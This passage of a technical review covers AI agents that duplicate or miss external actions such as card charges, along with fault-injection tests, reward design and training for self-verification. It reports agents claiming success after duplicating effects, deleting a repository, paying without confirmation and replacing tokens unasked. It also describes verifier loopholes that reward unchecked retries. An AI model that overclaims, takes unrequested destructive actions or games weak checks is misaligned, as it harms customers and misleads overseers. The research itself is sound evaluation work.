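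Cordon also recovered from bad local changes in all 15 trials, restoring the files in about 4 milliseconds so that the agent could continue. The best of three Git-based methods allowed the agent to continue in only 12 trials, because it did not restore changed file permissions.

Cordon can control only tools whose effects it can observe. It either blocks other tools or records that they crossed the boundary. Holding every external action suits some tasks better than others. A coding agent can finish its edits and tests before anything leaves the machine, but an agent booking a trip needs the hotel's answer before it can choose a flight, and the hotel can't answer a request that is still waiting in an outbox.

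### What an "ACID-compliant" agent guarantees

Sun, Wang and Li (2026), in *Agentic Transaction*, apply the vocabulary of transactions to an agent that analyses data. In each cycle, their ACID-Agent explores the data, writes and runs code, and validates the result. It adds the result to its workspace and memory only if validation succeeds. Otherwise, it discards the attempt and tries again, up to two more times.

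Sun and colleagues redefine the four ACID properties as "semantic" ones. Semantic consistency, for example, means that the outcome meets the task's objectives and constraints and fits the available evidence. A database can test a rule such as "no negative balance" exactly, but no program can test in general whether an analysis answers the user's question. ACID-Agent instead combines execution errors, a language model's review of the work, and a measure of model confidence.

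The confidence score for a piece of text with n tokens, which are words or parts of words, is

confidence = exp((1/n) × Σ log pᵢ),

where pᵢ is the probability that a small language model assigns to token i. For code, ACID-Agent calculates this score with and without the evidence from its exploration. If the evidence barely changes the score, the code probably doesn't rest on that evidence, and the agent tries again. The limits that trigger a retry are fixed numbers set by the researchers.

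Sun and colleagues tested ACID-Agent on KramaBench, which has 104 data-analysis tasks. With the Qwen3.5 model, ACID-Agent scored 74.6% and Anthropic's Claude Code harness scored 64.0%. The paper's abstract calls this difference of 10.6 percentage points a 10.6% improvement. With the stronger GLM-5.2 model, the scores were 77.4% and 74.2%, a gain of only 3.2 points.

These scores measure whether the agent's answers were right, not whether it has the properties of a transaction. The experiments included no crashes, lost acknowledgements or competing writers, and didn't count duplicate or leftover effects. A confidence check also differs from a database rule because a wrong analysis can pass the check, while a database rejects every transaction that breaks the rule.

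One result does support the transactional idea of keeping failed work out of an agent's context. On the benchmark's environmental tasks, the score fell from 90.0% to 78.3% when failed attempts could affect the agent's workspace and memory. Discarding them apparently helps the model reason, much as restoring files together with context helped the agents in the AgentRewind experiments. But the result doesn't show whether discarding failed attempts would keep a customer from being charged twice.

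### When two irreversible effects have to happen together

Holding effects back doesn't make their release atomic because, as Trofimov and Novikov point out, a harness can crash between two releases. Suppose a trip needs a non-refundable flight and a non-refundable hotel, and neither company offers reservations. Atomix can hold back both purchases until every check has passed, but it then has to make one before the other. If it buys the flight and the hotel turns out to be full, the customer has a non-refundable flight and no hotel.

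Atomix limits the damage by retrying the second purchase a fixed number of times. If the purchase still fails, Atomix stops and records which effects happened and which did not, so a person can take over.

The harness can do better if all but one of the services accept reservations, because the remaining purchase can serve as the pivot, as in a saga. If the hotel accepts reservations and the airline doesn't, the harness reserves the room, buys the flight, and then confirms the room. If the airline refuses the purchase, the harness only has to cancel the reservation. But if the purchase times out, the harness must find out whether it went through before the reservation expires. If the reservation lasts ten minutes and the airline can take fifteen to show a new ticket, the harness may have to confirm or give up the room without knowing whether there is a flight.

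## Testing for duplicated, missing and misreported actions

The safeguards described so far depend on contracts, adapters and logs that people write by hand, and one wrong entry can make them fail. A company therefore needs to test the model, harness and tools together before the agent acts on real accounts. The company can't rely on the agent's report, because in Li's tests agents called the task complete in 90% of the episodes in which they had duplicated an effect.

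### The procedure

For the $40 charge, a test has five steps.

1. Set up a copy of the billing service with invented customers, and restore it to the same starting state before every run.
2. Write down which effects the task requires and how many of each. Here it is one charge of $40 for invoice 1042.
3. Pick one write and inject a fault at the service boundary, where requests enter the service and replies leave it.
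4. Let the agent work until it stops, then let any request still in progress finish.
5. Count the effects in the ledger, and compare the count with the agent's report.

The copy can be real software. *AgentFaultBench* (Sachin Gupta, 2026) ran agents on an isolated installation of GitLab, a platform for managing software projects. Li's six services are simulations. Real software may behave in ways that a simulator's developer didn't anticipate, but a simulator can advance its own clock, so testers don't have to wait for a delayed charge to go through.

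The starting state needs a check too. In *Terminal Agents Suffice for Enterprise Automation*, Bechard, Marquez Ayala and colleagues (2026) tested agents on three business platforms and examined the records before and after each task, so that a task couldn't pass if the agent did nothing.

Where the test injects a fault determines what it can detect. To simulate a lost acknowledgement, the test software lets the service charge the card, then replaces the reply with a timeout. If it instead returned a timeout without running the tool, the first call would not charge the card, and an agent that always retried would look safe. Injecting the fault at the service boundary also exposes any automatic retries in the harness, which are hidden from the model.

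The effect ledger lists everything the services commit, including effects that a later action reverses. The agent must not have access to the ledger and can use only the services' ordinary queries, with their usual visibility lag.

Errors in the test itself are easy to miss, so it helps to run simple scripted agents whose results are known in advance. Li's script that always retried created duplicates only when the first request had taken effect. A script that queried first failed only on late commits, and one that reused its key never failed. A second, independently written grader also helps. Sachin Gupta built one that agreed with the original on all 1,879 known outcomes in the main experiment. But both graders read the same stored observations, so neither could detect errors in what the test software recorded.

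### One timeout, two worlds

A test that uses only one hidden outcome rewards guessing. An agent can get a perfect score by always retrying a timed-out charge if the charge never went through, or by never retrying if it always did. Testers can prevent this by running each task in two worlds that differ only in whether the action took effect.

| Strategy after the timeout | Charge did not happen | Charge happened | Passes both |
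|---|---|---|---|
| Always retry | One charge | Two charges | No |
| Never retry | No charge | One charge | No |
| Query, then retry if absent | One charge | One charge | Yes |

Shengyao Sun introduced such pairs for agents in *Did It Happen?* (2026), which Li describes. Sun built them from 81 templates for software engineering tasks and tested five models, some open and some available through a provider's interface. The models retried blindly about half the time unless they had a status query or a stable idempotency key. Sun excluded eventual consistency and partial commits, so the tests don't cover cases in which a status query returns a misleading result.

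*AGIBenchmark* (2026) uses the same idea without an error message. The first attempt to book a train, submit a refund or post an invoice returns a status such as "pending" in both worlds, but the action has taken effect in only one. In each of these tasks, the agent has a permitted way to check whether the action took effect, such as listing the traveller's bookings. Tasks that only involve reading and answering have no such pair of worlds, because they contain no action whose outcome could be in doubt.

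A pair works only if nothing reveals which world the agent is in. Li's benchmark returns byte-identical replies and advances the clock equally in both worlds. The agents' first action after the timeout matched in 87% of pairs, while two runs of the same world matched 82% of the time. If the agents could tell the worlds apart, the pairs should have matched less often than the repeated runs.

Liu and colleagues extended the design to three worlds, in which the original request is still in progress, has succeeded without the agent seeing it, or has failed. They replayed each recorded decision in every world that their prompts left open. An unprotected retry creates a duplicate in the first two worlds, and leaving the task unresolved omits the action in the third. GPT-5.6 Luna's 11 retries with the invalid "candidate recovery key" all succeeded in the world where the original had failed, so a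 test confined to that world would have counted them as safe recoveries.

IdempotencyBench (Gopnal Swamy, 2026) also grades agents against a hidden ledger, under several ways of handling retries. According to Li, it reports results for scripted agents, which are fixed programs with no language model making the choices. The results support the claim that a key prevents duplicate actions only if it stays the same across retries, but they can't show how often a language model would keep the key the same.

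### What to count

For each required effect, let r be the number of times the task calls for it, x the number of times it occurred during the run, and ℓ the number still in place at the end. Li's measures, slightly simplified, are as follows.

- Task success: ℓ ≥ r for every required effect, and no damage to unrelated records.
- Exactly-once success: task success, with x ≤ r for every required effect.
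- Duplicate rate: the share of runs in which x > r for some effect.
- Missing effect: ℓ < r.
- Damage to unrelated records: a change to something outside the task, such as a refund of last month's charge.
- Overclaim: the agent reports completion although the task failed or a duplicate remains.

In the earlier example of a double charge with a refund, the ledger might read:

```
 0.3 s   charge $40, invoice 1042
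36.3 s   charge $40, invoice 1042
50.2 s   refund $40, second charge
```

One $40 charge remains at the end, as the task required, so a grader that checks only the final balance would pass the run. But in the ledger x = 2 and ℓ = 1, so the run does not count as an exactly-once success.

| What happened | x | ℓ | Task success | Exactly-once success | Overclaim if the agent reports completion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
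| One charge | 1 | 1 | Yes | Yes | No |
| Two charges | 2 | 2 | Yes | No | Yes |
| Two charges, one refunded | 2 | 1 | Yes | No | No |
| No charge | 0 | 0 | No | No | Yes |
| One charge, and a refund of an unrelated one | 1 | 1 | No | No | Yes |

The refunded charge doesn't count as an overclaim, because no duplicate remains. A company that wants its agents to disclose such mistakes needs a stricter rule requiring reports to mention every duplicate that occurred.

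Even without a refund, the final state may not show that an action was repeated. Writing the same value twice leaves the same value, so Xu counted operations in the target database's own records.

Tests also need to report missing effects alongside duplicates, since an agent can avoid every duplicate by giving up. When Sachin Gupta gave GPT-4o mini advice on how to recover from tool errors, it fully succeeded in 124 of 216 runs, compared with 142 of 216 when it got a neutral reminder. In all 20 cases where only the run with advice failed, the agent hit a rate limit (a temporary refusal because of too many requests), made no further tool calls and reported that the task was incomplete. The advice told the agent to report blocked steps, which may have caused this, but the experiment didn't isolate the reason.

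### What graders of the final state have missed

Bechard and colleagues' graders check that the requested record exists, but not whether anything else changed, so the researchers later examined every request to change something in the logs of 5,825 runs. Their terminal agent writes its own commands to a platform's programming interface, while their tool-use agent chooses from a fixed list of tools.

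In 200 of the terminal agent's runs on ServiceNow, a platform for managing IT support, the task was to create a single record. The agent created two records in two of those runs. The grader passed one of the two runs, in which the agent had filed problem reports PRB0040003 and PRB0040004 when the task asked for only one. The tool-use agent created no duplicates in its 200 runs, but it succeeded in only 2% of them, so the absence of duplicates is weak evidence that it reliably avoids them.

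The audit also covered tasks that asked only for information, so any write was unrequested. The terminal agent attempted a write in 9 of 465 runs and the tool-use agent in 2 of 466. One task asked for the token that gives access to a GitLab news feed, and three of the four models tried to replace the token instead of reading it.

These rates are low, but the researchers didn't inject lost acknowledgements or late commits. They also examined requests and replies but didn't compare each platform's full state before and after. Requests are a poor substitute for a ledger. The platforms refused 31% of the terminal agent's attempted writes, so counting every repeated request as a duplicate would greatly overstate the number of duplicates.

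Other audits have found larger gaps. In *Scoring Recovery-Time Agent Security* (Retinraj, 2026), checking 12 recorded runs for harmful recovery actions reduced the number of apparent completions from 10 to 8. *Near-Miss* (Rabinovich, Boaz and colleagues, 2026) found hidden policy failures in simulated airline customer service. Depending on the model, these occurred in 8–17% of runs that changed records, even where the final records were correct.

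Some of the gap depends on how strict the tester's requirements are. In AgentFaultBench, 318 of the 1,879 runs with known outcomes reached the correct state but failed the full requirements. All 318 lacked a valid final report in the prescribed format, and 311 had also skipped required reading. Skipping a check is a warning sign, but it doesn't harm a customer the way a second charge does, so testers should report the two separately.

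### Other kinds of fault test

Several other tools inject faults without tracking whether a failed write took effect. They are useful for different questions.

*ReliabilityBench* (Aayush Gupta, 2026) combines faults with repeated runs and reworded tasks. Gemini 2.0 Flash's success rate fell from 96.9% to 88.1% when the instructions contained paraphrases, irrelevant details and corrections, which is a reason to test an agent on more than one wording. However, the benchmark's simulated timeouts return an error without running the tool, so a retry can never duplicate an action that succeeded despite the error.

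*AgentCheck* (Mazumder and Lia, 2026) helps developers check whether a repair to an agent works. It records a tool's replies during a normal run, then replays them with one reply changed to simulate a fault. After the developer modifies the agent, it injects the same fault again. The library has 120 scenarios covering 12 types of fault, including stale data and malicious instructions. On the weakest agent, adding retries raised the pass rate for timeouts from 3 in 10 to 10 in 10. Retries suit a tool that only looks something up, but not one that charges a card, because the card could be charged twice.

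*When Messages Go Wrong* (2026) describes AgentChaos, which alters replies from the language model's provider to test how agent software handles damaged model output. A fault in the billing service would not reveal this.

### What zero duplicates can establish

Suppose a test injects 500 faults and the agent creates no duplicates. If the true duplicate rate were p and the trials were independent, the chance of this result would be (1 − p)⁵⁰⁰. The upper end of a 95% confidence interval is the value of p at which that chance falls to 2.5%:

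p = 1 − 0.025^(1/500) ≈ 0.007.

The true rate could therefore be as high as about 0.7%. Over 10,000 faulted writes, that still allows about 70 duplicates.

| Faulted trials without a duplicate | 95% upper limit | Duplicates this allows in 10,000 faulted writes |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3.6% | About 360 |
| 500 | 0.7% | About 70 |
| 960 | 0.4% | About 40 |
| 5,000 | 0.07% | About 7 |

The third row matches a real test in *UndoBench* (2026), which reports no duplicates in 960 runs on services that discarded repeated requests. In 17 of those runs, an error at the model's provider stopped the agent before it called any tool, so a duplicate was impossible. Such runs should not count as evidence of safety. Li excludes runs in which the agent never attempts the write that was set to fail.

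Trials based on the same task are not independent either. Li corrects for this by replacing the number of trials n with an effective number,

n_eff = n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ),

where m is the average number of trials per task template and ρ measures how similar the results within a template are. If the 500 trials came from 10 templates and ρ were 0.1, they would be worth about 85 independent trials. The upper limit would rise to about 4%, which allows more than 400 duplicates in 10,000 faulted writes.

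Bechard and colleagues' results show how strongly an agent's successes and failures can cluster by task type. With Claude Opus 4.6, their terminal agent succeeded on 78.7% of ServiceNow tasks, which came in 33 types with ten variants each. If successes were independent, it would be expected to complete all ten variants for about 9% of the types (0.787¹⁰). It completed all ten for 40.6% of them, because its failures were concentrated in the others. Adding new types of task to a test is therefore often more useful than repeating old ones.

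Leaving out runs that crash can bias a comparison if one version of the agent crashes more often on hard cases. Sachin Gupta instead calculated the smallest and largest differences in success rate that the crashed runs' unknown outcomes allowed. For GPT-4.1, advice seemed to raise the success rate by 1.06 percentage points, but the possible differences ranged from −4.63 to +11.11 points.

### Why the test rate is not the production rate

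Many communication faults are too rare or too dangerous to wait for in live use, so testers create them on purpose. A test with a fault in every run measures how the agent responds to faults, but not how often it will meet them. The expected number of duplicates in production is

writes × share of writes with a fault × share of those faults that end in a duplicate.

The test estimates only the last term. If 0.5% of writes lose their acknowledgement, as in the opening illustration, 10,000 faulted writes correspond to 2 million writes in total.

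The mix of faults in a test matters as much as their number. Suppose an agent duplicates 1% of writes after lost acknowledgements and 60% after late commits. A test with equal numbers of each fault gives a duplicate rate of 30.5%. If 5% of the faults in production were late commits and the rest were lost acknowledgements, the rate there would be about 4%. Testers should publish a separate rate for each type of fault, so that a company can weight the rates by how often it sees each one.

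The wording of the task can change the result even more. In Retinraj's experiments, when the first write had never happened, models made a valid recovery in 39 of 576 episodes with the original wording and in all 576 after Retinraj clarified the instructions. A test should use the agent's production prompts and tool descriptions.

A company can estimate how often faults occur by counting timeouts and server errors in its harness logs. Redelivered requests don't show up as faults in those logs because they return an ordinary success message. To find them, the company has to compare the service's records with the list of actions its agents intended.

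## Training agents to verify their own actions

A company whose tests reveal duplicates can repair its tools and harness, or it can try to change how the model behaves. The argument for changing the model is that tool contracts don't cover everything. Many tools in Trofimov and Novikov's census had no annotations, and many internal systems have no documentation. A model that checks the outside world after every important action could use such tools without waiting for a written contract. It could also judge results that no fixed query captures, such as whether a reply to a complaint answers it. If the evidence remained unclear, it could ask a person before acting again.

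Engineers can encourage agents to verify their own actions by prompting, fine-tuning or reinforcement learning. Prompting adds instructions to the model's context but doesn't change its weights, the numbers that training adjusts. Fine-tuning adjusts the weights so that the model imitates example runs. In reinforcement learning, the model acts, a program scores the outcome, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely.

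### Telling the model to check

*Rethinking Verification in Agent Harnesses* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared 17 ways of getting agents to check their work, using seven models and two sets of coding tasks, Terminal-Bench and SWE-bench Verified. The table shows the range of average accuracy changes, in percentage points, for each type of design.

| Type of design | Terminal-Bench | SWE-bench Verified |
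|---|---|---|
| An instruction at the start | +1.2 to +3.3 | −1.1 to +3.9 |
| Reminders during the work | +3.5 to +5.4 | −0.3 to +3.6 |
| A further check when the agent tries to finish | +0.7 to +6.0 | −0.5 to +6.2 |
| Review by a separate model | +5.9 to +9.5 | +3.9 to +6.6 |

The separate reviewer starts with a fresh context, can run its own tests, and has no permission to change the work. The reviewer added at most 25% to the cost, whereas rejecting the agent's first attempt to finish added 48% to 76%.

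Checking can also do damage. Qwen3.7-Max passed one task without any special instruction, but failed it when instructed to verify its work by running what it had built through its intended interface. To prepare for another test, it deleted a code repository, which removed a necessary deployment script. The instruction is sensible for software in a sandbox, but a billing agent might follow it by charging another card. The harness should therefore limit whatever checks an external action to read-only tools.

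### Verify by Doing: rewriting the checks during a task

Lin, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Verify by Doing*, let language models revise their own instructions as they work. The weights stay fixed, so the method improves the harness without training the model. One model, the Actor, does the task, and another, the Evaluator, checks it. After two initial attempts, each round goes like this:

1. The Actor attempts the task twice, once with its current instructions and once with a proposed revision.
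2. The Evaluator inspects the resulting files and records with tools, and lists which requirements the attempt satisfied, violated or left unresolved.
3. A reviewer compares the current and proposed Evaluator instructions on the same attempts, and adopts the revision only if its findings have better support.
4. The Evaluator's findings determine which attempt to keep. The Actor's revised instructions survive only if the attempt that used them wins.
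5. An editor turns the findings into proposals for the next round.

In one marketing task, the Actor overlooked a way to retrieve a contact sheet, and the Evaluator found it. The editor turned this into an instruction for the Actor and a new check for the Evaluator, which from then on tested any claim that something was unavailable.

On AutomationBench, which has 600 office tasks, the method raised the pass rate from 22.3% for a single attempt to 37.0%. Choosing the best of six attempts with the original Evaluator reached 31.2%, so much of the gain comes from having several attempts to choose from. The method's pass rate fell to 34.3% when the Evaluator could only read records of the attempts, without inspecting anything itself, and to 35.4% when its instructions couldn't change.

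The method has no separate penalty for duplicated effects, so a second charge would count against an attempt only if the Evaluator checked for it. A more basic obstacle is that an agent can't charge a customer's card six times and keep the best attempt. Lin and colleagues acknowledge that irreversible actions limit the method and that the Evaluator may miss delayed effects. The method suits work that an agent can repeat in a sandbox before sending anything outside it.

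### PALADIN: fine-tuning on examples of recovery

Most training examples for tool use show tools that work. In *PALADIN*, Vuddanti, Chittiprolu and colleagues (2025) trained models on examples in which tools fail and the agent recovers. They prepared and used these examples in four steps.

1. They took tasks from an existing collection, ToolBench, and injected failures such as timeouts, server errors and damaged replies. They cut off each run at the first failure.
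2. GPT-5 wrote the rest of the run, guided by a dictionary of more than 55 failures and recommended responses. The agent might retry, correct its request, switch tools, or stop and explain.
3. They fine-tuned four open models on about 50,000 runs, 80% with failures and 20% without.
4. When the finished agent meets an error, software finds the most similar failure in the dictionary and supplies the recommended response.

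The training minimises

L = L_SFT + λ L_rec.

L_SFT measures how badly the model predicts the example runs, and L_rec measures this only for the passages that show a recovery. The weight λ therefore makes those passages count more.

The recovery rate is the share of injected failures from which the agent recovered.

| Model | Before training | After training | After training, without the dictionary |
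|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 23.8% | 89.7% | 61.4% |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 37.7% | 94.7% | 73.3% |
| AM-Thinking V1 | 49.9% | 96.1% | 81.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 21.8% | 79.8% | 48.6% |

The last column shows that the models learned to recover, but that a lookup table in the harness produced much of the improvement. Training also reduced overclaims. Gemma falsely reported success in 71% of its failures before training and in about 17% after.

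PALADIN does not penalise duplicated effects, and its examples may even teach them. The dictionary's entry for a timeout prescribes a retry with increasing delays, on the grounds that timeouts are usually transient. The entry includes an instruction to distinguish a failure to connect from a failure to receive a reply, but it prescribes a retry in both cases, even though a charge may already have gone through in the second. GPT-5 simulated the tools and graded the results, and none of the four measures counted repeated effects, so an agent that charged a customer twice and then finished the task would count as having recovered.

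### Examples that treat a repeated write as a mistake

Kovalenko and Redchych (2026), in *Small agents should know what their tools do*, built a simulated office in which every tool declares whether it changes anything, whether the change is permanent and whether repeats are safe. A program replays each run and fails it if the agent repeats a write that isn't idempotent, takes an irreversible action without confirmation, or changes a record without reading it first. The researchers fine-tuned small models on correct runs from this office and public examples of tool use.

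After fine-tuning, a 4-billion-parameter model's success rate rose from 53% to 99% on familiar kinds of task, and from 74% to 83% in an online shop whose tools never appeared in training. But in the shop, the fine-tuned model paid, cancelled or refunded without confirmation 24 times in 547 tasks, compared with 7 times before training. In some purchases, the agent paid again after the user objected to the wording of its answer.

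The model had apparently learned to confirm actions based on the office tools' names rather than the kind of effect. Kovalenko and Redchych added each tool's declared effect to its description and varied the tools' names, but this reduced the unconfirmed actions only from 24 to 19, which wasn't statistically significant. The result weakens the argument that a trained habit will carry over to undocumented tools, at least for small models.

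Training also failed to make the agent ask for help. Some tasks identified a contact by a first name that two people shared, so the agent had to ask which one the user meant. No version of the model did. The training runs had not rewarded asking in this situation, so better examples might teach it. Explicit examples of mistakes, including repeated writes, taught the model nothing beyond what it had learned from the correct runs.

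### StateForge: rewarding the resulting state

Reinforcement learning needs only a way to score the outcome, not a correct run to imitate. In *StateForge*, Fei, Xin and colleagues (2026) score the outcome by comparing the data before and after the agent's work. They built 544 simulated environments and 1,697 tasks.

1. They ran a sequence of tool calls from a starting state S₀ to a final state S_g, and recorded the difference as the target, Δ = Diff(S₀, S_g).
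2. They generated a written task from the target, and checked that the task asked for every change in the target and for nothing that the target lacked.
3. They collected runs under three conditions. The agent received the whole task at once, or received it in stages, or had to cope with a disruption such as the loss of a completed update.
4. They kept only runs that produced exactly the target, with no extra changes left at the end, and fine-tuned the model on the most efficient of these.
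5. They continued with reinforcement learning. For each task, the model made several attempts from identical copies of S₀, and training favoured the attempts that scored above the group's average.

The score for an attempt is 90% the state reward and 10% a reward for correctly formatted calls. The state reward is

R_goal = matched changes / (target changes + U),

where U is a penalty for changes that the task didn't require. An unwanted record counts once for each value it contains.

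Suppose a task requires two changes, a new $40 charge and an invoice marked "paid", and suppose each charge or refund is a record with three values. The formula then gives these rewards:

| State at the end | Matched changes | U | R_goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| One charge, invoice marked paid | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| No charge, invoice marked paid | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Two charges, invoice marked paid | 2 | 3 | 0.4 |
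| Two charges and a refund, invoice marked paid | 2 | 6 | 0.25 |
| Two charges, one later deleted without trace, invoice marked paid | 2 | 0 | 1 |

StateForge therefore penalises a duplicate if it remains at the end. The last two rows show the weaknesses of checking only the final state. An agent that refunds the second charge scores lower than one that leaves the customer overcharged, because the refund is another unrequested record. An agent that can erase the duplicate gets full marks, even though the effect occurred twice.

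A reward can avoid the second weakness by using the run's history. *Learning What to Change* (2026), which trains agents that help students, saves a snapshot of the data after every tool call, so a change is visible even if the agent later overwrites it. To avoid the first weakness, the program would also have to recognise a refund as a repair.

StateForge's 4-billion-parameter model averaged 84.4% on the customer-service tasks of τ²-bench before training, 85.3% after fine-tuning and 91.2% after reinforcement learning. On this test, reinforcement learning, which scores the model's own attempts, helped much more than fine-tuning, which has it imitate selected runs. Fei and colleagues don't report how often the trained agents duplicated an effect. The disruptions they introduced also differ from a lost acknowledgement, because the agent sees the result of each one and doesn't have to guess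 whether an earlier request succeeded. Selecting the most efficient runs for fine-tuning may also have removed some in which the agent made extra checks.

### Rewards that pass a repeated write

If the program that scores outcomes in reinforcement learning overlooks duplicates, training does not discourage the agent from creating them. *Finding Side-Effect Loopholes in AppWorld and WorkArena Verifiers* (Abrich, 2026) audited the scoring programs of two benchmarks that researchers also use for training. AppWorld simulates everyday apps, and WorkArena sets tasks on the ServiceNow platform.

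The audit adapts mutation testing, in which engineers insert faults into a program to see whether its tests catch them. Abrich took the benchmark's correct solution to a task and edited it, for example by omitting a step, changing a value or repeating the last write. He ran the edited solution from a clean start, inspected the stored data with a separate check, and then ran the benchmark's verifier. He counted a pass from the verifier as a confirmed error only if the separate check had found the wrong result.

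In AppWorld, he repeated the last write in 48 tasks, three from each of 16 templates.

| Result | Tasks |
|---|---|
| The verifier rejected the run | 9 |
| The verifier passed the run, and the repeat had added no countable change | 33 |
| The verifier passed the run, and the repeat had created a duplicate | 6 |

The six duplicates came from two templates. In one, the agent has to request money from coworkers who haven't paid their share of a dinner. The correct solution sends three requests and the edited one sends four. The verifier matches requests by recipient, so the two requests to the same person look like one. In the other template, the agent adds the same song to a queue twice.

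Abrich repaired both by adding tests that require exactly one new request for each coworker who still owes money, and exactly the requested number of new songs. The added tests rejected all six runs with duplicates. They passed all six correct runs and all 13 older agent runs that the original tests had accepted.

The WorkArena loophole concerns extra changes to a form rather than repeated writes. A script on the page sets a flag if the agent fills in a field that the task didn't mention, but submitting the form usually loads a new page and erases the flag. When the verifier ran only after submission, it passed all 36 valid runs in which the agent filled in an extra field. Another 48 planned comparisons failed for technical reasons and support no conclusion. Running the verifier after each field caught some extra changes but missed all eight cases in which the agent filled in a text or reference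 field last. A copy of the verifier that stored the flag outside the page rejected all 12 runs with an extra change and accepted all 12 correct runs.

The two verifiers rejected 252 of 261 runs with an omission or a wrong value. In the other nine, the omission was harmless because the form already contained the right value.

Three published reinforcement learning methods reportedly used 90 AppWorld tasks for training, which is the size of the official training set. That set includes the three dinner tasks. The methods' rewards depend only on the tests, so a run with a duplicate request earns the same reward as a correct one. Abrich points out that such a reward neither discourages nor encourages the duplicate. He trained no model, so the audit doesn't show that any agent has learned to exploit this. In older AppWorld runs, 29 of the 249 that created a payment request sent the same one twice.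 None of those 29 was among the 89 runs that passed the benchmark.

The loophole would do more harm if the training included timeouts. Suppose that half of the charges that time out have gone through, that a query always reveals whether a charge has, and that a run earns 1 if it passes the tests and 0 otherwise.

| Behaviour after a timeout | Average reward if the tests ignore duplicates | Average reward if the tests count charges |
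|---|---|---|
| Always retry | 1 | 0.5 |
| Never retry | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Query, then retry if the charge is absent | 1 | 1 |

If the tests ignore duplicates, an agent that retries without checking earns as much reward as one that checks first, and takes fewer steps on average (1 instead of 1.5). Any reward for speed would then train the agent to stop checking.

### How reliable agents' own checks are

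In *Can Terminal Agents Trust Their Own Verification?*, Luo, Wei and colleagues (2026) measured how accurate the checks that agents already make are. They ran ten agents on Terminal-Bench and used language models to find the first point in each run where the agent had a complete solution. They then recreated the state at that point in a fresh environment and ran the official tests, so that they could compare the agent's own verdict with the test result.

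| Question | Average over ten agents |
|---|---|
| How often did the agent check a complete solution? | 99.5% |
| If the solution was wrong, how often did the check find an error? | 61.4% |
| If the check found an error, how often was the solution really wrong? | 92.7% |
| If the check found no error, how often was the solution right? | 51.5% |
| If the check correctly found an error, how often did the agent repair it? | 49.4% |

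Multiplying the detection and repair rates suggests that agents caught and fixed only about 30% of their wrong solutions. Agents' reports of errors deserve attention, but their reports that a solution was correct were little more reliable than a coin toss. Still, the agents' work after their first complete solution raised the share of correct solutions by an average of 25.4 percentage points.

*A Decade in a Day* (Wu, Tao and Guo, 2026) examined 581 runs on desktop software in which the agent reported completion but the saved file was wrong. The researchers detected a check by the agent in 569 of them. In 416 of those, the agent had read back the saved file, and in the other 153 it had relied on a weaker check. Only 12 runs contained no detected check, so reminding agents to check would have helped with few of these failures.

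All 581 runs failed, so they don't show how many mistakes the agents' checks caught in other runs. A separate experiment suggests that checks catch many mistakes. When Wu and colleagues told agents not to use commands that read the state of a file, the success rate on 368 tasks fell from 72.3% to 60.3%.

### What more training could fix

Forgetting to check is the easiest fault to fix with training, but coding agents seldom forget at the end of a task and check less often while they work. In experiments by Zhang and colleagues, agents followed only 6% to 14% of their edits with a recognisable check before the next edit or the end of the run. Missing these checks matters more when actions have external effects, because an agent that charges the wrong customer should discover the mistake before it emails the receipt.

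Agents that check their work poorly have more room to improve. Luo and colleagues let a small model work until it had a full solution, then had a stronger model take over to check, repair and recheck it. They trained the small model only on the stronger model's part of the runs that ended correctly. This raised success on Terminal-Bench by 10 to 17 percentage points over the original models. It also beat training on the stronger model's complete runs by 4 to 9 points, probably because the small model learned to find the kinds of mistakes it makes itself. Because the method selects runs by their final state, it does not separately penalize an effect that happened twice.

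Training can also reduce overclaiming if it scores the agent's report against an effect ledger. The scoring should give credit for "the outcome is unknown" when that is true. Otherwise the agent learns that a confident guess scores higher than admitting uncertainty.

### What training cannot supply

Some failures come from the software rather than the model's habits. In the mapping program QGIS, one command changes the appearance of the markers on a map's corners, but Wu and colleagues found no command that reads the setting back in any of the four versions they examined. Training a model to look for such a command won't help if none exists.

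The same holds for a timed-out charge if the service offers neither a key nor a query. Let q be the probability that the charge went through, and assume that otherwise it never will. Because the agent can't tell the two cases apart, it retries with the same probability p in both:

P(exactly one charge) = p(1 − q) + (1 − p)q ≤ max(q, 1 − q).

If q is one half, training cannot raise this above 50%. Li's proof about late commits shows that repeated checks don't remove the limit when a request may still take effect later. Training can teach the agent to recognise the situation and hand the charge to a person. Doing better than that requires the owner of the billing service to add a key or a query that settles the outcome.

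## Whether safety from duplicates depends on the model, the harness or the tool

A company that wants fewer duplicates could use a better model, change its harness, or ask the owners of its tools to make them support idempotency keys. In September 2026, Li compared these options using a simulator called LIMBO, which repeats the same task with the same fault while varying the model, the harness or the tools. The study covers 25,930 episodes, each one agent's attempt at one task.

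### The design of LIMBO

LIMBO has six simulated services whose guarantees vary, as they do in real companies.

| Service | Writes | Accepts a key? | How an agent can check a write |
|---|---|---|---|
| Social media | Publish a post | On one of four platforms | A list of posts, which lags by up to three minutes on one platform and doesn't exist on another |
| Billing | Charge, refund | For charges; full refunds are naturally idempotent | An up-to-date list |
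| Tickets | Create, comment, change status | No | An up-to-date list, or a search that lags by up to two minutes |
| Email | Send | No | A sent folder that lags by up to two minutes |
| Database | Insert, batch insert, upsert | No | An up-to-date query |
| Deployment | Start a deployment | No | An up-to-date list |

The twelve task templates include billing several customers, announcing a software release and refunding a duplicate charge. Every instruction ends with a request that each action happen exactly once. Besides using the services' tools, the agent can wait on a simulated clock, ask an on-call operator for help, or finish with a report that lists any uncertain operations. The operator checks what really happened and answers after 15 simulated minutes.

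There are twelve faults, four of which share the last row of this table.

| Fault | Reply to the agent | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Lost request | Timeout | Nothing |
| Lost acknowledgement | Timeout | The write took effect |
| Late commit, fixed delay | Timeout | The write takes effect 90 seconds after the agent sent it |
| Late commit, variable delay | Timeout | The write takes effect after 40 seconds to 2 hours |
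| Accurate server error | Internal server error | Nothing |
| Misleading server error | Internal server error | The write took effect |
| Partial batch | Timeout | The first half of the batch took effect |
| Redelivery | Success | The write took effect twice |
| Brief unavailability, rate limit, lasting outage, or renamed field | An error that reports the refusal | Nothing |

Li tested nine models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, xAI and Microsoft. Six count as frontier models: GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6 Sol, GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5.5, Gemini 3.8 Flash and Grok 4.7. MAI-Code 1.1 Flash and GPT-5.4 mini are weaker. The combined results exclude GPT-4.1, which completed only 87% of its runs because of a usage limit.

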